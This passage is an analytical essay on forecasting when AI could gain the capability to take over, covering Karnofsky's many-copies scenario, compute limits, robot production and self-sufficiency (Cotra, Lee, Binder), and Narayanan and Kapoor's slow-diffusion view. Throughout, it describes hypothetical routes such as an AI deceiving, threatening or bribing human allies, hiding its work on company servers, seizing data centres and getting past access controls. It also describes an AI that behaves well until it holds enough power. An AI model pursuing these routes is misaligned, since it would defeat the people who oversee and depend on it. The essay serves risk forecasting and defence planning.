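The copies would need equipment too. In Karnofsky's main scenario, people supply much of it because AI is useful. Over time, companies give AI a part in important decisions and let it operate vehicles, robots and perhaps military aircraft. The AI mostly behaves well while its numbers and responsibilities grow. It could also win human allies by deceiving them, threatening them or promising to treat them well after it takes power. These allies could own property and sign contracts on its behalf.

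This part of the argument makes a lag of zero hard to defend. Karnofsky doesn't estimate how long AI would take to spread through the economy or collect its own resources, but neither would happen on the day a company finished training AGI. The lag would be shorter if less capable AI had already spread widely, since companies could replace it with AGI in jobs where AI already had access to money and machines.

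### Dependence on hardware that people control

If people realised that AI was trying to defeat them, they could switch off the data centres. Epoch AI found that five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. A few companies and governments could therefore shut down most of the copies if they acted together and still controlled their own equipment.

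Karnofsky replies that AI would first secure a base that people could not easily shut down. It might use servers that officially belonged to human allies, or hide what it was doing on a company's own machines. Governments might hesitate to attack a base with enough allies and weapons, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. He adds that a huge population of AIs could fit in a fairly small space.

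With 2026 hardware, that last claim doesn't work for a population as large as the one in his example. At the computing power he assumes per copy, 320 million copies would need about 133 million H100-equivalents, more than eight times the world's stock at the end of 2025. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. The copies would need about 190 such sites and over 200 gigawatts of power, which nobody could hide. A secret base with 10,000 H100s could run about 24,000 copies. Better chips and software would raise that number, but most of the population would still depend on other people's data centres.

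So AI might need to keep control of the large data centres during a conflict, and Karnofsky's argument for this relies on weak computer security. There is some evidence of that weakness. In a test described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. But polls listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* detected no increase in cyber incidents among American adults between June and September 2026. Breaking into a system is also easier than keeping control of it when its owners can cut the power. Even if AI controlled the data centres, it would need people or robots to maintain them.

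### Rival systems

Karnofsky rejects the idea that a balance of power between companies and governments would protect people. If all their AI systems have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate against them, what matters is how AI's total resources compare with humanity's.

But different companies' systems may not cooperate. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had less than a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If only one company's models tried to take over, people could use other companies' models to find the rogue copies, repair security holes and defend important systems. The relevant number of copies would then be only that company's, and the defenders could have several times as many.

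The defenders' models might be less capable, though. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. At today's pace of progress, that lag might not outweigh a large advantage in numbers. But it could during a software intelligence explosion, when six months might bring several years' worth of progress. Rival systems are therefore a better defence if takeoff is slow.

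### What date the argument gives

If the copies could win immediately, a forecaster would give takeover capability the same date as AGI. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for top-human-expert-dominating AI would then put it in 2029 and 2033, respectively. Those dates could be slightly late, because Karnofsky's argument requires only AI about as capable as ordinary skilled people.

At the earliest, Karnofsky's argument puts takeover capability at the arrival of AGI. It shows that forecasters shouldn't assume a takeover requires superintelligence, because a very large number of human-level systems with access to the economy and to weapons could be enough. But the argument doesn't establish that they would have this access when AGI arrives, and without it takeover capability could lag AGI by months or years.

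### What would change the number of copies

AGI would start with more copies if it arrived later. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total stock of AI computing power grows at that rate too, a company with a tenth of it (a somewhat larger share than OpenAI had in 2025) could run about 24 million copies at the end of 2027 and 380 million at the end of 2030. These figures use Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power needed to run each copy. A slowdown in chip production would reduce the 2030 figure.

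The cost of running the best new models is also worth watching, because a tenfold increase in the first AGI's running cost would cut the number of copies to a tenth. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. This makes an existing system cheaper to copy, but the first AGI could be expensive if it had to reason at great length or keep months of work in memory.

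Much of the hardware may also be in use already. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while capacity grew 3.4-fold. If this continued, a company with a new AGI would have to divert chips from paying customers to run millions of copies. It might do so if AGI earned more, but a company that kept serving its older models could run fewer copies at first.

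A smaller training run for AGI would lower Karnofsky's original count, but would not reduce the number of chips in the world. It could also let more companies build AGI, including some that nobody was monitoring, so backslashN sees Kaplan's figure as bad news for agreements that rely on tracking large data centres. Limiting the number of copies by law would not remove this danger. Karnofsky warns that if people ran only a few human-level systems while a lot of other computing power was available, a single escaped system could rent or break into enough of it to make many copies of itself.

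## Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee on AI that can survive without humans

Any number of AI copies would still need data centres, power stations and chip factories, which people keep running today. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) forecast when AI would become self-sufficient, meaning able to keep itself running and growing without those people. In January 2026 she thought this might happen within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

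The AI would have to repair and eventually replace everything it runs on to stay switched on. With today's technology, that means operating many robots. To grow, it could first make its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once it ran out of these improvements, it would have to mine very pure quartz, make silicon wafers, etch them into chips, and build the data centres and power plants to run them. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra adds that it would need to find substitutes for materials that ran short and guard against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

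There may be no clear day when AI reaches this point. Cotra expects a period when robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs, and nobody is sure how hard those people would be to replace. She also thinks companies in the AI industry will adopt the necessary automation within a couple of years of it becoming possible. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, would probably disagree.

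### Extinction and political control

An AI that wanted to survive would not kill everyone before it was self-sufficient, because it would still need people to maintain the power grid and replace worn-out chips. The date of self-sufficiency is therefore a reasonable estimate of the earliest date an AI would deliberately cause human extinction. It isn't a strict limit, because an AI might not care about its own survival, or might gamble on building the robots it needed before the power ran out.

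Ruling people takes less capability than surviving without them, since governments have always depended on the people they govern to grow food and repair roads. An AI could also trick or force people into building its robots and factories, and become self-sufficient only after it had taken control. Cotra thinks a current model that tried to take over would probably try to reduce its dependence on humans, so people could watch for signs of that now.

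### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee debated the forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, put the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at under 10%. His median was fifty years, and he gave a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen. Cotra kept her ten-year forecast. Counting from 2026, her median falls before 2036 and his around 2076.

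Cotra and Lee disagree much less about how clever AI will become. Lee had written on Twitter, as Cotra reminded him, that he would not be surprised if AI had the cognitive abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years. If it does, his median implies that AI would be able to run the machinery about forty years before it had the robots to do so.

Lee bases his caution on years of reporting on robots and self-driving cars. Six years before the debate, he went to George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee wasn't sure exactly why, but he suspected a mixture of repairs, the cost of the people who look after the robots, and thin profits. Thin profits may be less of a problem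 for a robot that can do any manual job, since most manual work is worth more than delivering lunch.

### Brains or bodies

Companies already make tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots are not very useful. Cotra thinks this is mainly because the AI controlling them is bad. With self-driving cars, too, the car was good enough long before the software was. If she is right, better AI would make existing robots much more useful.

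Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. The human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can make very precise movements. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack even the sensors to record what a human hand feels, so developers can't collect the data they would need to train a better brain. Collier also gave the usual reply that robots may not need to copy the hand. Self-driving cars have cameras that are worse than human eyes, but make up for it with radar and lidar.

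Remotely controlled robots partly test whether hardware limits what robots can do, because a human does the thinking. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since used remotely controlled machines for underwater construction and surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, two rigid fingers with no sense of touch. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, concludes that hardware is not the limit.

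These examples support Cotra because they show that a skilled operator can do a lot with a poor robotic hand. But a surgical robot is specialised and has trained staff to maintain it, while Lee is asking for one body that can do most of what a person does. Nobody has shown that today's humanoids could do that, even with a human operating them.

The evidence from factories fits either view. MERICS's *Embodied AI*, a report from a German think tank that studies China, quotes the founder of the robot maker UBTech as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories were "only half as efficient as humans". They struggle to assemble cables and insert small parts, and inadequate AI could cause these problems as easily as inadequate hands. Videos of robots dancing and kickboxing don't help decide between the two views, because engineers have usually programmed the movements in advance or are controlling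 the robot remotely.

In the debate, Cotra asked whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If they could, the remaining problem would be cost, which usually falls as production grows. Lee conceded that very cheap and reliable robots could do most tasks even with poor hands, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

### Robots that break

Lee put more weight on durability. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. If a motor in the elbow wears out every week and the robot has to go back to the factory, it will never pay for itself.

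On Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If it lasted only a week, it would cost about $180 an hour, six times as much as the worker. If it lasted a year, it would cost about $3.40 an hour before electricity and repairs, or twice that if it worked at half a person's speed.

The case is weaker where wages are lower. MERICS gives an average price of 300,000 to 500,000 yuan for a Chinese industrial humanoid. At Chinese wages of 80,000 yuan a year, a robot must cost no more than 160,000 yuan to pay for itself in two years.

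Companies will build millions of robots only if they expect to make money, so profit matters while humans are still around. Once humans were gone, profit would no longer matter to an AI, but the robots would have to repair one another faster than they broke down.

### From 10,000 robots a year to 100 million

Lee agreed that growth becomes fairly predictable once companies are making robots that are good enough. He guessed it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. His earliest plausible date for self-sufficiency was twenty years away, which would fit a prototype in ten years followed by ten years of growth, the fastest in his range.

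Suppose companies make 10,000 adequate robots a year. To make 100 million, they must increase production 10,000-fold, which takes 13.3 doublings.

| Output doubles every | After 5 years | After 10 years | Time to reach 1 million a year | Time to reach 100 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 320,000 | 10 million | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| 2 years | 57,000 | 320,000 | 13.3 years | 26.6 years |

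Whether yearly doubling (the first row) is fast enough for Cotra's forecast depends on how many robots AI needs. She spoke of millions of bodies, and production that doubles every year would supply that many within ten years, but not 100 million. If production doubles every two years, it would fall far short of both numbers in that time.

The number of doublings also depends on how long the robots last. If each robot lasted only a week, keeping 100 million at work would take 5.2 billion new ones a year, or almost six more doublings. But as Lee said, robots that break every week would not be a major obstacle if AI needed only a thousand of them. That would take 52,000 robots a year, about as many humanoids as companies will make in 2026.

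Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted over 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 and projected more than 50,000 for the full year. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report an industry body's count for China alone that is nearly twice as high for the same six months. Starting from 50,000 in 2026, production would reach 100 million a year in 2037 if it doubled every year, and in 2048 if it doubled every two years.

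Recent growth has been faster than either. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months. At that rate, it would pass 100 million a year in 2032. But they don't trust the trend, because the numbers are still tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Counterpoint Research found that entertainment, research and training-data collection accounted for more than 60% of shipments in early 2026, while manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehouses 5%. The market research firm IDC (2026) forecasts 510,000 humanoids in 2030, which would mean doubling about every 14 months from now on.

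Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The number is rising rapidly, but he was thinking of robots that do a growing share of people's work, and robots hired to dance at shopping centres are weak evidence of that.

### What limits production

Even with unlimited money, robot makers would run short of some parts. Denain and Rivière identify the precision reducer as the main one. A reducer is the gearing that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40, so the world's entire current supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, or fewer if the robots had very dexterous hands. Reducer makers can expand production, though, because reducers need much less precision than computer chips and no clean rooms.

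A new factory also takes six to nine months to build in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, and between 40,000 and 120,000 people to run them.

Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots suddenly become good enough to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They think makers could clearly produce 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They check this against American production in the Second World War, when the growth of fighter production rose from 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold, though it took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. If robot production doubled every year after 2030, it would reach 100 million a year between 2034 and 2037. That is close to Cotra's date, but it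 depends on a breakthrough by the end of 2027.

### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary managers and workers run the factories. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar consider what happens when AI runs them and robots build more robots. At first, AI would direct human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers. They estimate that, with current physical technology, the robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year, which matches the faster row of the table. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

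Binder also gets a doubling time of about a year, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys electricity, ore and machining. Binder replaces the workers with robots and chips, then calculates how fast the economy could grow if it put its output into making more of itself. The one-year estimate assumes 2017 production methods, and allowing for construction raises it to somewhat under two years. Today's economy grows much more slowly because new factories need human workers, who can't be manufactured.

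Even so, growth would start slowly. In Binder's model of the transition, which starts when AGI arrives, total production takes several years to double and electricity generation takes about four. Robot production grows from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. If AGI arrived around 2030, that would put large-scale robot production in the mid-2030s.

These estimates help explain why robot production may not keep doubling at its current rate. Makers can double production in six months now because they buy motors, steel and batteries from a much larger economy. At 100 million robots a year, they would be making more machines than the world's car industry does, and their suppliers would have to build new mines and power stations. The last few doublings would then take about as long as doubling the whole industrial economy.

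Lee could accept this arithmetic and keep his forecast, because Binder assumes that AI able to do any remote job could also operate capable robots, while Lee doubts that anyone will soon build a good enough robot body.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

AI would also need to know how to do the work. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought it might take the rest of humanity decades to get the chip factories working again. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine, and much of this knowledge is tacit, learned on the job and never written down.

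Cotra answered that companies will train AI on this work while the experts are still there, because automating it is profitable. She also said AI may become so good at learning that it can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee questioned whether automating a chip factory would be profitable. It would save some salaries, but the factory might not run any faster, and he assumed that most of the routine work was already automated. The workers are there for when a machine goes wrong. Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and Collier added that the United States has too few trained people to make many more itself. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but suspected that the hard part was passing on what the Taiwanese experts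 know.

If he is right, companies have an even stronger reason to get this knowledge into AI, so his point partly supports Cotra. It is less clear that they can do it. An AI can practise coding millions of times at little cost, but a mistake in a chip factory can ruin expensive wafers, and the AI would get few chances to learn from rare faults.

AI would have some time to learn after humans were gone, because chips last for years. It would have to keep the power on from the first day, but it would have a few years, though not decades, to restart chip production.

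### The last 1% of the work

Chip factories are a small part of what AI depends on. Collier asked how anyone could automate the thousands of other industries that supply them, where the incentive is often weaker. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do this work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, but language models learned to code, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time, because developers trained them on a very broad range of text. Cotra expects physical work to follow the same pattern.

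Lee expects companies to keep choosing specialised machines because they are cheaper and last longer. A robot bolted to the floor does 90% of a job, and a person carries the parts over to it. The remaining human tasks are also scattered around the world. If AI needs metal from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do what the robots can't. Others have to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables.

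Binder answers this kind of objection by arguing that if people must still do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen can do it, so production can grow 20-fold before running out of workers. By then, AI will probably have learned the remaining tasks.

That argument works for growth, but it fails if everyone is dead. An economy that needs people for 5% of its tasks could grow explosively while they were alive and stop soon after they died. An industrial explosion could therefore begin years before AI was self-sufficient, and AI with a vast robot army might still have a strong reason to keep some people alive.

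### AI that directs human workers

Cotra suggested a weaker milestone, in which people do the physical work and AI supplies the knowledge. Workers with no special skills would wear cameras and earpieces, and AI would tell them what to do. Lee thought this could be possible a decade or more before robots could affordably do everything people can. Subtracting a decade from his median gives about 2066 at the latest, and he may well expect it much sooner.

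This milestone removes most of Lee's objections, since human bodies already have good hands and heal themselves. The AI would still need the tacit knowledge, and it would need people to obey, which Lee hoped they would refuse to do.

How hard it would be for an AI to make people obey depends on how many people it needs. Cotra thought that millions of robots might eventually need only thousands of people to help them. Lee thought tens of millions of people was more realistic because there are so many scattered jobs. An AI might control thousands of people, about the population of a small town, with only threats or bribes, but to control tens of millions it would have to run something like a country, with police or armed robots to enforce its orders.

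Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, but nobody has counted them. She would like researchers to map the whole production chain, from mines to data centres, and track how many people it could lose without affecting the AI. That number would be more useful for dating takeover capability than the date when AI no longer needs anyone.

### Skipping the robots

Cotra's forecast doesn't depend entirely on humanoid robots. A superintelligent AI in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. AI that ran on such machines might never need to automate today's mines and chip factories.

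Machines like these would make the earlier doubling example almost irrelevant. If each one copied itself once a week, their numbers would grow 10,000-fold in about three months.

Lee thinks that smart enough AI would probably find a way to survive without humans, but that it might need a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. He said that engineers are nowhere close to building a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch, even though aeroplanes outdo birds in many ways. Self-repairing cells may be just as far beyond ordinary manufacturing. This is partly why he gives some chance to "never".

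Bacteria show that microscopic machines can copy themselves quickly using common materials, but not how long it would take to design one that could also run an AI. Cotra doesn't think anyone can put the probability of this route very low, and she sees the speed of invention as one of her main disagreements with Lee.

### Years of progress per calendar year

Cotra's preferred measure of takeoff, the pace of physical technology, can quantify that disagreement. In her 2026 essay in Planned Obsolescence, she supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in physical technologies such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress, at the average pace of the past 20 years, these fields would make in each calendar year after that.

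On the fast view, AI that automates its own research becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology barely changes. The AI then takes months, weeks or even days to invent things that would have taken people centuries.

On the slow view, AI's self-improvement also accelerates, but only once AI has automated its physical production, including chips and power. People would see robots and factories changing before AI could do all of science. The world would still become unrecognisable within years of that point.

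On the sceptical view, automated research makes progress modestly faster or only keeps it from slowing down, so there is no takeoff.

Suppose that human scientists would need another 100 years to invent self-copying machines that could support AI, and that AI automates science in 2030. At 1.5 years of progress per calendar year, the machines arrive around 2097, and robots would probably make AI self-sufficient first. At 20 years of progress per calendar year, the machines arrive in 2035. At 400, they arrive within three months. These numbers are invented, but someone holding any of the three views could make a forecast much like one of these. Actual forecasts might be even further apart, because Cotra expects people who believe in a slow takeoff to also expect automated science later.

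The fast view is open to an objection much like the compute objection to a software explosion. Scientists can think of an experiment in an afternoon and then wait months for cells to grow or a material to wear out. Better AI could choose experiments more wisely and simulate some of them, but it would still have to wait for the rest. To make centuries of progress in a few weeks, it would have to avoid almost all slow experiments.

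The rate also affects whether one AI project could overpower everyone else. At 400 years of progress per calendar year, a project with a six-month lead would have weapons 200 years ahead of its rivals'. At 20 years of progress per calendar year, the same lead would put it ten years ahead, and at 1.5, only nine months.

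## Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on slow diffusion

Lee's median is fifty years mostly because robots are hard to build. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect decades of delay even in office work, where AI needs no body, because people and organisations are slow to change how they work. They make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, which they are now expanding into a book. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but gradually and under human control.

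Narayanan and Kapoor's view challenges the usual way of dating takeover capability. Greenblatt, Davidson and the AI Futures Project estimate how long AI would take to become far more capable after AGI, then treat some level of capability as enough for takeover. On Narayanan and Kapoor's account, no level of capability in a laboratory is enough, because AI would also need access to money, machines and decisions, which people can refuse to give.

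### Four stages with different speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to economic change into four stages. The table uses the software engineering example from AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote Narayanan gave to machine learning researchers that July.

| Stage | What happens | In software engineering | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
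| Methods | Researchers improve what models can do | Better language models | Computing costs, too much attention to popular ideas |
| Applications | Developers turn models into products | Coding agents | Testing in the real world, where mistakes are costly |
| Adoption | People and firms start using the products | Programmers learn to direct the agents | Habits, training |
| Diffusion | Firms, laws and customs change to suit the technology | Perhaps each team has its own tailor-made software | Reorganisation, regulation |

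Progress can be fast at one stage and very slow at the next. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve by practising, but they took more than two decades because they have to practise on real roads, where a bad driver can kill people. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Cotra distinguished two delays. Developers must wait for the AI to encounter enough real situations to learn from, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

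Where mistakes are dangerous, the delay can be very long. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways their developers don't foresee. The health software company Epic sold a sepsis prediction tool that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

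The last stage is the slowest. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. Electricity did not clearly raise productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, when owners had rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan said in the keynote that this stage takes decades, and that for AI it has not really started, even in software engineering.

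He also thinks companies hesitate for a good reason. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, in which case a company can give it only those tasks. Or it might fail at random on any task, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. Most benchmarks give both kinds of agent the same score. When Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

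### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment, and they think discussions of superintelligence confuse power with intelligence. People today have roughly the same brains as people before agriculture, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. An AI's power can also vary without any change to the model. On an isolated computer, a model can only answer questions, but with an administrator's password at an electricity company, the same model could black out a city.

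In these terms, takeover capability is a form of power. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a chain in which growing capability leads to growing power, which leads to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence mostly assume that very capable AI will become powerful, and try to make sure it has good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable AI from becoming powerful. They propose ordinary engineering controls, such as giving a system only the access its task requires, monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit.

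So the lag after AGI does not naturally end at superintelligence. A superintelligent system with little access might be unable to take over, while a less capable one that ran a country's banks and power stations might be able to. Narayanan and Kapoor titled a May 2025 essay "AGI is not a milestone" because they think no capability threshold leads to sudden effects. In the keynote, Narayanan said that self-improving AI, AGI and superintelligence are separate kinds of progress, and that none implies the others.

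But capability and access can partly substitute for each other. A more skilled hacker needs fewer passwords, and an AI good enough at persuasion could get people to give it access they never meant to give. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI will rarely be far better than people using AI. For example, they predict that it will not meaningfully beat trained human teams at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

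The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to the essay, argues that there is no reason for the limit to lie at the human level, because exceptional people keep surpassing the previous best and forecasting has improved a great deal since the 1980s. Narayanan and Kapoor think this misses their point, since they count better tools as part of human ability. But their comparison depends on people being able to trust those tools. If the AI advising human defenders shares the attacker's goals, they lose most of the help that was supposed to keep them level with the attacker.

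### Adoption before AGI

Even if AI can gain power only through ordinary adoption, the lag after AGI could be short, because adoption has already begun. Suppose, with invented numbers, that institutions need 30 years from 2023 to give AI enough access for a takeover, and that AGI could use that access at once. If AGI arrives in 2030, takeover capability follows 23 years later, in 2053. If AGI arrives in 2045, takeover capability still comes in 2053, but the lag is eight years. If AGI arrives in 2060, the access is already in place and takeover capability comes the same year.

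In this example, an early AGI has the longest lag, the opposite of what Greenblatt expects. A forecaster who believes in slow diffusion should therefore not add the same number of decades to every AGI date.

The example assumes that AGI gets the same access as the weaker AI it replaces. Companies can switch an online product to a new model in a day, but those with a lot to lose might test it first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to try AI on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. This would catch an AI that misunderstood its instructions or behaved recklessly, but not one that behaved well until it had enough power. Such an AI would also cause none of the accidents that normally make companies and regulators more careful. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that current models sometimes deceive people, but they regard this as an engineering problem. They point out that developers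 can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI to detect deception.

### AI companies as their own first users

The AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, when the pace depends on the boldest ones. Its scenario depends on adoption by the AI companies, the government and the military, so a hospital that waited 20 years to use AI would not slow an intelligence explosion inside an AI company.

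All four stages can happen inside such a company. The staff who improve the model also build tools with it, use those tools and reorganise their own work, with little regulation to slow them down. The automation of Anthropic's research in 2026, which Chan and colleagues reported, is consistent with this. It took months, whereas factories took 40 years to adapt to electricity.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improving AI would still run into obstacles outside the laboratory. Narayanan gives the example of a cancer cure designed by AI, which would have to go through clinical trials that often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. This is a good reason to expect slow progress in medicine, but an AI trying to seize power would not wait for a regulator's approval. It would still have to test new weapons or machines, so the objection has some force against a takeover that depends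 on new physical technology, but much less against one that depends on hacking, money or existing weapons.

They also doubt that companies are close to automating research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an August 2026 post on their newsletter, describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the main question of an unpublished paper. The paper's authors then graded the work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that the agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The test covered only two papers, but the result agrees with other evidence that AI does worst on tasks without a clear goal and automatic scoring.

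If a company did automate its research, it would probably have to give AI a good deal of power. The AI would write the training code, decide which experiments to run and use most of the company's chips. The company could limit the AI's access and check its work, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but every check that needs a person slows the research down. They expect market forces to favour careful companies, and cite Waymo, which had a better safety record than its self-driving rivals and outlasted several of them. But customers and regulators can't see how much freedom an AI company gives its own agents as easily as they can see a car crash.

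The military is a larger gap in the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave it out of their essay because it involves classified systems and needs a separate analysis. The omission matters little for a forecast of economic growth, but an AI that controlled weapons might be able to take over with hardly any access to the rest of the economy. The AI Futures Project notes that in 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. The contracts show that the military wants to use AI, though not that it intends to let AI control weapons.

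### Access without permission

AI might also take access that nobody offered. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that human criminals can cause harm with AI without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. The same is true of an AI that breaks into a computer system on its own initiative.

They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who admires the original essay and accepts its case for slow economic change, but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. He can consistently hold both views because, as Narayanan and Kapoor explain in a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, their argument about safety is largely different from their argument about the economy.

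Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders can use the same tools as attackers. Programs that automatically search for security flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. These programs have mostly helped defenders, who can examine their own systems more thoroughly than an outsider can. In biology, an attacker still has to obtain materials and equipment and learn practical skills, so governments can intervene at those points. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same measures would protect people from misaligned AI.

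But defences have to spread through society too. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as badly defended, and describe the US government's record on this kind of protection as underwhelming. If institutions take decades to adopt useful AI, they may be just as slow to adopt AI that fixes their security flaws, and an attacker needs only one weak system to start from. So although slow diffusion protects people from an AI that waits for permission, it may make them more vulnerable to an AI that acts without permission.

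The AI Futures Project adds that ordinary security is designed for an opponent of limited skill and patience. A good password stops most criminals but not a national intelligence service, and an agency that expects to face such a service also has to worry about whether its own staff are loyal. Access controls could still hold back an AI of roughly human ability for some time. The AI Futures Project agrees that they are useful at that stage, but expects AI to become capable enough to get past them.

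### AI that speeds up its own adoption

AI might also face shorter delays than earlier technologies did if it can help remove them. Electric motors could not redesign factories or train workers, but AI might do the equivalent. The AI Futures Project suggests that superintelligent AI could persuade officials to cut regulations, and that AI will need less practice as it gets better at learning. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed may reflect how badly current AI learns from experience.

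Faster learning would shorten only one of the two delays that Cotra described. An AI that needed ten hours of practice instead of ten million would not have to wait for data, but people might still refuse to let it practise on them, and a law against using it would still apply. The AI would also have to learn separately in each workplace, because much of what organisations know is unwritten.

Persuasion is harder to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers persuading people to act against their own interests, and they rightly point out that experiments in which the subject has little to lose are weak evidence about this. But an official may gain personally from giving AI more authority, through lower costs or less work, even if the decision is bad for everyone in the long run. An AI would not need superhuman persuasion to convince an official who already wanted to agree.

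AI also fits into existing work more easily than earlier technologies did. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospital's involvement. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such surveys can count trivial uses, and cite another in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Doctors who ask still make the decision themselves. For takeover capability, how often people let AI act without checking matters more than how often they consult it.

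### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything they can, faster and at lower cost. All five agree that AI will broadly be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it would not be normal if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade.

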